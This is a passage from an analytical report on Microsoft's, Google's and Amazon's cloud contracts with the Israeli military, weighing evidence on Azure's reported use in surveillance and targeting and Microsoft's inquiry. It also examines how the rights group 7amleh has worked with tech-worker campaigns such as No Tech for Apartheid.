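Microsoft supplied the military with an estimated **19,000 hours of engineering support** during the war, roughly a year of full-time work for nine or ten people. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, values this work at $10 million in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Microsoft's Israel ties during Gaza massacres exposed in leaked files*, which relays Drop Site's reporting, gives the same total for support and consultancy, with a further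 $30 million under consideration in 2024.

The hours are probably the most important of these figures for judging responsibility, because engineers who advise a customer are likely to learn something about the work, while storage can run for years without anyone at the provider thinking about it. The total doesn't show what these engineers worked on or what they learned.

### Did Azure feed targeting?

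Microsoft has confirmed that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, which include translation. Details about the amount of data and the special security arrangements come from leaked documents.

The claim that Unit 8200 used the stored calls to plan air strikes rests on three unnamed sources from the unit. One said that when officers planned to strike a person in a crowded area, they would use the system to examine calls made by people nearby. This is testimony rather than documentary evidence, but it comes from insiders and is broadly consistent with what an intelligence officer told the AP about searching intercepted conversations on Azure. Sources also told The Guardian that the military used the archive to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank. Several insisted that it had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis, although it did not prevent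 the 7 October attack.

No published document shows that Azure fed data into AI targeting systems such as Lavender. The Guardian wrote that the military used the archive "alongside" its AI targeting tools, which could mean that officers consulted the two separately. 7amleh went further, saying the reporting had shown that the surveillance apparatus "contributed to AI-driven targeting systems". The May letter is more careful, referring to "potential integration" with those systems.

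Other parts of the letter depend on inference. The groups list Ofek 324, an air force technology unit that manages databases of potential targets, among Microsoft's reported customers. That makes Azure's use in targeting more plausible but doesn't show that the target databases were on Azure. The groups also quote Col. Racheli Dembinsky calling the army's cloud a weapon, but they don't mention that she was describing the army's internal cloud.

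A senior Microsoft source told The Guardian that the company had held talks with Israeli defence officials and stipulated that they must not use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. If that is true, Microsoft recognised that its systems could be used this way and relied on the customer's word that they would not be.

### What Microsoft has done since

Neither Microsoft nor the groups appear to have published a reply to either letter. The company's response is known only from its announcements and press reports.

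In early May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, would step down at the end of the month. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises his record and gives no reason beyond "a new professional path". *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business daily Globes, reports that a team from headquarters had come to Israel several weeks earlier to examine sales to the Defense Ministry. It says the team had summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over management of the subsidiary.

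EFF cited reports that Microsoft had "fired" Haimovich, but the company has not confirmed this. The inquiry in Israel began before the groups sent their May letter. No Azure for Apartheid, the campaign of current and former Microsoft workers, accused the company of trying to cover up its actions, according to The National (2026).

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June with a five-page "final update", Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It announced five measures:

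- stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or a political situation changes
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously

The review of clearances addresses a weakness. Sources told Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, that the inquiry looked at employees in Tel Aviv who felt torn between the company and the Israeli military after 7 October. Several who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. If headquarters depends on such employees to report a problem, it may well never hear of it. The cleared Israeli team that Google planned for Nimbus carries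 the same risk. But Microsoft has promised only to look at the arrangements and make changes, and outsiders cannot check the result.

The full review remains unpublished. The summary describes its findings in a few sentences and adds almost nothing to what Microsoft said in September 2025. Microsoft still does not name the unit involved or the services it disabled, mention the staff departures, or offer any remedy. It confirms that it continues to sell software, Azure and AI services, including translation, to the ministry.

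Whether Microsoft has broken its promise depends on how one reads it. In August 2025 it promised to share "the factual findings" of the review, and it could argue that the summary does so. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), a press release of 7 December from another coalition of legal groups, describes the promise as "a full and complete report", which is more than Microsoft offered. Still, a few sentences are too little to report from a ten-month inquiry, and they leave readers unable to judge whether the cut-off covered everything that broke the rules.

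In September 2026, Middle East Eye reported that Microsoft had signed a $125 million contract with Israel in 2024, during the first year of the war, and that the company did not confirm what it had supplied to the Defense Ministry (Shehadi 2026, *Revealed*). Haksöz Haber's *Soykırımın teknoloji ayağı*, a Turkish report on the same story, describes it as a contract for software licences. Those might be for Windows and Office, which the ministry also buys from Microsoft. The contract shows that the relationship is valuable, but it reveals little about surveillance. It also predates the cut-off, so it is not evidence that Microsoft went back on that decision.

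A complaint in the Netherlands may put more pressure on Microsoft. In their May letter, the groups said that Al-Munaseq, an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli permits to work, travel or get medical care, runs on Azure. On 7 December 2026, the campaign groups Ekō and The Rights Forum asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate the app. They relied on records from a Microsoft whistleblower, and Amnesty's Security Lab confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*. Amnesty signed both letters, so it is not neutral, but its finding is technical evidence rather than an inference from a customer list.

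Permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with GPS switched on. The complainants also warn that the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, though they do not present such tracking as proven. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reports that Microsoft told the Anadolu news agency it would investigate and answer regulators' questions, and that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor customers' workloads.

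In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing similar legislation, +972 Magazine reported. The Dutch complaint relies on data protection law instead, but both legal risks arise because the data is in Europe.

### Does a cut-off only move the data?

The Israeli military seems to have turned to other cloud providers. Microsoft noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data at issue to a competing cloud. By May 2026, according to estimates in Globes, defence computing units had shifted a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simple products such as desktop software. If the leaked Nimbus terms are accurate, the archive may have moved from a company that could shut it down to one that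 has agreed not to, which would be no improvement for the people whose calls are in it.

The campaigners have responded by pressing all the providers at once, since switching works only if another provider is willing to take the data. When EFF announced the first joint letter, it also wrote to Google and Amazon again, urging them to do "at the very least" what Microsoft had done.

This answer is reasonable, but the same Nimbus terms are an obstacle to it. The military could also move the data to its own servers. One source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that using Azure cost significantly more than buying servers would have. Building that capacity would take time, though, so a refusal by all three companies would probably make the archive slower and more awkward to run. It would not stop the interception, which Israel carries out through its control of Palestinian telecommunications.

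Under the Guiding Principles, a company should end its own contribution to a harm whether or not a competitor steps in. How quickly it leaves also matters, because it loses most of its leverage once it has gone. Before disabling the services for good, Microsoft could have made restoring them conditional on deleting the recordings. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms of service, but it has not disclosed whether it asked for anything to be deleted.

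## How does 7amleh work with tech workers and other campaigners?

The best-known opposition to the cloud contracts comes from the companies' employees. 7amleh supported them publicly from early on and has since interviewed and spoken alongside some of them. It does not appear to have founded or joined either of the main worker campaigns, No Tech for Apartheid and No Azure for Apartheid.

### How No Tech for Apartheid began

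Google and Amazon workers learned about Project Nimbus in May 2021, during an earlier round of Israeli bombing in Gaza. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community*, published in July 2022, they say their employers usually celebrate contracts of this size internally, and infer that management kept quiet about this one to avoid protests.

Workers at each company wrote to management that May, then found each other and formed a joint committee in June. Gabriel Schubiner, a Google software engineer, told Tech Brew (2022) that much of the organising at Google had begun with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract for the project in 2018 after staff protested.

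On 12 October 2021 the Guardian published a joint letter from Google and Amazon workers, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They asked both companies to pull out of Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. Nearly 500 people had signed by then, according to a supporter quoted by Common Dreams (2021). Arab News' *Google and Amazon employees call on tech businesses to end contracts* gives higher counts, nearly 1,000 at Amazon and more than 600 at Google, presumably because the letter stayed open for signatures.

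The day after the letter appeared, more than 40 outside organisations launched No Tech for Apartheid to support it. Their announcement, Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers in Demanding Amazon and Google End*, quotes that group's director, Evan Greer, as saying that "[n]othing short of Amazon and Google ending the Project Nimbus contract is acceptable." Waging Nonviolence (2022) reported that by September 2022 organisers also wanted Google to reject future defence contracts, fund relief for Palestinians and protect workers' freedom of speech.

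The outside groups gave the workers legal advice, press contacts and public endorsements. InfluenceWatch's *No Tech for Apartheid*, a critical profile, describes the campaign as a project of two American groups, Jewish Voice for Peace and the Muslim-led MPower Change. It reports 62 endorsing organisations and more than 96,000 petition signatures by April 2024, and cites Time magazine's figure of over 200 members at Google. Google has dismissed the protests as the work of organisations and people "who largely don't work at Google". Most of the campaign's public supporters probably don't work there, but workers started the campaign.

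### 7amleh's part

Neither the launch announcement nor the list of 11 founding groups that Common Dreams (2021) published mentions 7amleh. Neither list is complete, so 7amleh could still have been among the 40-odd groups, but there is no evidence that it was.

The earliest known link is a comment that Nadim Nashif, 7amleh's director, gave to Arab News for an undated article, apparently from late 2021, about the workers' letter. Nashif said that Google and Amazon were "further entrenching" an illegal occupation, and that technology companies "must listen to their employees" or face the consequences. His comment endorsed the workers but did not amount to joining their campaign, and in the published remarks he did not himself call for the contract to be cancelled.

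In September 2022, 7amleh headed the 13 signatories of a solidarity statement that opposed retaliation against tech workers and called their activism inside the companies "essential" (7amleh (2022)). Ariel Koren, a Google employee who had organised against Nimbus, had just resigned publicly, and 15 more workers had come forward with their own stories, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus are Sharing Stories and Organizing Action this Thursday* (2022). Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change also signed the statement, which criticises Nimbus by name but does not demand that the contract be cancelled or mention No Tech for Apartheid.

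The clearest joint event was a webinar that 7amleh hosted with the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of labour organisers, on 21 November 2024. 7amleh's *Palestine Advocacy and Tech Worker Suppression* (2024) lists as speakers Eric Sype, 7amleh's US organiser, and Mohammad Khatami, a No Tech for Apartheid organiser whom Google had fired that April.

In November 2023 the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, co-hosted a panel in support of the campaign. One speaker, Mona Shtaya, urged tech workers to keep up their activism through "speaking up, leaks, petitions", according to DAIR's *#NoTechForApartheid*. Shtaya had been 7amleh's advocacy and communications manager, but the panel was not a 7amleh event. By then she worked for another group, Digital Action, according to the speaker list posted by the journalist Antony Loewenstein.

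7amleh's yearly Palestine Digital Activism Forum seems to connect it more with rights groups than with workers. Jillian York of EFF spoke there in June 2024 (EFF, 2024), but there is no sign of a session with the worker campaigns.

7amleh also did not sign HuMENA's *No tech for genocide*, in which more than two dozen groups, many of them digital rights organisations, condemned Google for dismissing workers who protested in 2024. The groups demanded that Google reinstate the workers and end its part in Nimbus. 7amleh may not have been asked to sign, but doing so would have let it call for cancellation alongside its usual allies.

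### No Azure for Apartheid

The Microsoft campaign grew out of a petition for a ceasefire in Gaza that employees started on 6 November 2023. About 1,000 people signed within days. In May 2024 the organisers published a broader petition as No Azure for Apartheid, on No Tech for Apartheid's own blog. They made four demands, which Action Network's *Microsoft* sets out:

1. Stop supplying Azure to Israel's military and government, and end its partnerships with both.
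2. Publish its dealings with Israel's state, armed forces and technology companies, and commission an independent audit of them.
3. Publicly call for a permanent ceasefire.
4. Keep Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied employees safe, and protect pro-Palestinian speech and fundraising at work.

7amleh has had less contact with this campaign than with No Tech for Apartheid. It interviewed a Microsoft worker who described the campaign's origins, and it has defended Microsoft employees' speech. After workers found that Microsoft was blocking internal emails with "Palestine", "Gaza" or "genocide" in the subject line, 7amleh and MPower Change objected in a joint statement, *Civil Society & Human Rights Groups Condemn Microsoft’s Discriminatory Censorship on Palestine*. Workers reported that Microsoft said it was limiting "political speech", but that emails with words such as "Israel", "Ukraine"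 and "abortion" still went through. The two groups also asked Microsoft to end "any complicity" in human rights violations, but did not name the campaign or a contract.

Lawyers have put pressure on Microsoft separately. On 2 December 2025 seven organisations warned the company and its executives that they could be liable for aiding atrocity crimes, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Microsoft's Aiding of Israel's Genocide Against Palestinians Exposes Company and its Leadership* (2025). 7amleh was not one of the seven, but Sype supplied a quotation for their press release, saying that shareholders should know how far Microsoft's services exposed the company to legal liability.

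### What each side gives the other

Tech workers can put pressure on a company from inside, and they have some knowledge that outsiders lack, mostly first-hand knowledge of how their employers treat dissent. They may know less about the contracts than outsiders assume, because most of the organisers did not work on Nimbus. The organisers wrote that they learned about its restrictions on refusing service "along with the rest of the world".

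7amleh has contributed mainly by recording that treatment. For *Delete the Issue*, a report for 7amleh, Fine (2024) interviewed 25 current and former employees of companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, PayPal, Apple and Cisco. Google workers told her that moderators locked internal discussions of Nimbus as "inappropriate" or unrelated to work. They also said Google had removed a vigil notice as hate speech. The notice showed a candle and the words "Vigil for Mai". Mai Ubeid, a graduate of a Google-funded coding course, had been killed by an Israeli air strike in Gaza.

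Fine concludes that there is a "systemic and structural bias" against Palestinians and their supporters in these companies. Twenty-five accounts can't establish that, especially as her methods section doesn't explain how she found the interviewees. The accounts are better evidence of what happened to particular people, and several describe similar treatment at different companies. She interviewed nobody from Amazon, and in one place she calls the campaign "No Tech for Occupation", which suggests that the two organisations were not especially close.

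Campaigners do use the report. Tech for Palestine's *Israel and Big Tech* quotes it as evidence of how companies discipline their staff.

7amleh also has access that the workers lack. It meets regularly with Google and has a seat in the Global Network Initiative, while No Tech for Apartheid said in April 2024 that in three years it had "yet to hear from a single executive". 7amleh's staff also make their case to international rights groups, as its advocacy manager did in ISHR's *Human rights defender's story*. There is no public record of whether 7amleh has raised the workers' demands in any of these places.

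### Protests and dismissals

On 16 April 2024, No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google offices in Silicon Valley, New York and Seattle. More than 100 protesters took part, and Google fired 28 employees the next day, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Police had arrested nine of them. Google dismissed about 20 more within a week, bringing the total to 48 by The Verge's count and 50 by the campaign's.

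Berger (2024), in *These mass, illegal firings will not stop us*, reported that Google justified the firings by saying protesters had physically impeded colleagues' work, kept them out of its facilities and refused repeated requests to leave. The campaign said that some of those dismissed had not taken part. Google called this "nonsense" and said all of the first 28 people dismissed were "definitively involved in disruptive activity". One Palestinian-American with family in Gaza, whom Fortune (2024) called Oreo to protect his identity, said he had never joined the sit-ins.

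7amleh repeats the figure of 50 as fact, although the CNN article Fine cites for it attributes the number to the organisers. Fine includes the claim about bystanders but not Google's denial.

At Microsoft, the first dismissals came in October 2024, hours after a lunchtime vigil and fundraiser for Gaza at the company's headquarters. No Azure for Apartheid says its organisers Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr had followed the rules of an employee giving programme, and that Microsoft had tried to shut the event down.

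In April 2025 two employees, Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration. Aboussad shouted at Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, that he had blood on his hands, and threw a keffiyeh onto the stage, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft fired her the following Monday. In its letter to her, the company called her conduct "hostile" and said she could have raised her concerns confidentially with a manager, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft dismissed more protesters that August.

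In October 2025, Amazon fired Ahmed Shahrour, a Palestinian employee who had publicly protested against its contracts with Israel. Qadi presents the case in 7amleh's annual report as an example of retaliation, but does not say what reason Amazon gave. Readers need that reason to judge whether Amazon punished him for his opinions or for breaking workplace rules.

### Where the demands agree and differ

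Workers and rights groups both want the companies to disclose their dealings with Israel and submit to an independent assessment. No Azure for Apartheid wants its audit to apply the UN Guiding Principles, the standard 7amleh uses. The workers and rights groups differ mainly on which business the companies should end and how much evidence is needed first.

| Who | What should end | On what grounds | Main methods |
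|---|---|---|---|
| No Tech for Apartheid | Nimbus and all ties with the Israeli military | The customer's conduct is reason enough | Petitions, sit-ins |
| No Azure for Apartheid | All Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government | The customer's conduct is reason enough | Petitions, vigils, interrupting events |
| 7amleh and its partners, in their letters to Microsoft | Business with the Israeli military and other state bodies that contributes to grave abuses | Evidence of the contribution | Joint letters |
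| The seven groups behind the legal warning | Services that Israel uses illegally | Breach of the law | Notice of liability |

An Israeli government hospital that keeps its patient records on Azure would lose the service under No Azure for Apartheid's first demand. Under the joint letters, it could keep the service unless evidence tied that business to abuses. The letters' narrower demand is easier to defend to a company or a court, and it does less harm to Israeli civilians. But it depends on evidence that the companies and the Israeli government mostly keep secret. The workers don't need that evidence because they object to the customer itself, but a company can't satisfy them by closing a few accounts.

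The two approaches may still help each other, since a company facing protests at its own events has more reason to accept a moderate request. The Real News Network argues that Microsoft's partial cut-off in September 2025 would not have happened without both the journalism and disruptive protests by its workers. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because the Guardian's investigation and a new round of protests and dismissals both came in August.

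Nearly all of 7amleh's documented cooperation with tech workers concerns their freedom to speak, which is close to its older work on censorship and doesn't require it to take a position on cancelling Nimbus. Its regular meetings with Google may be another reason it is cautious about taking one, though 7amleh has not said so.
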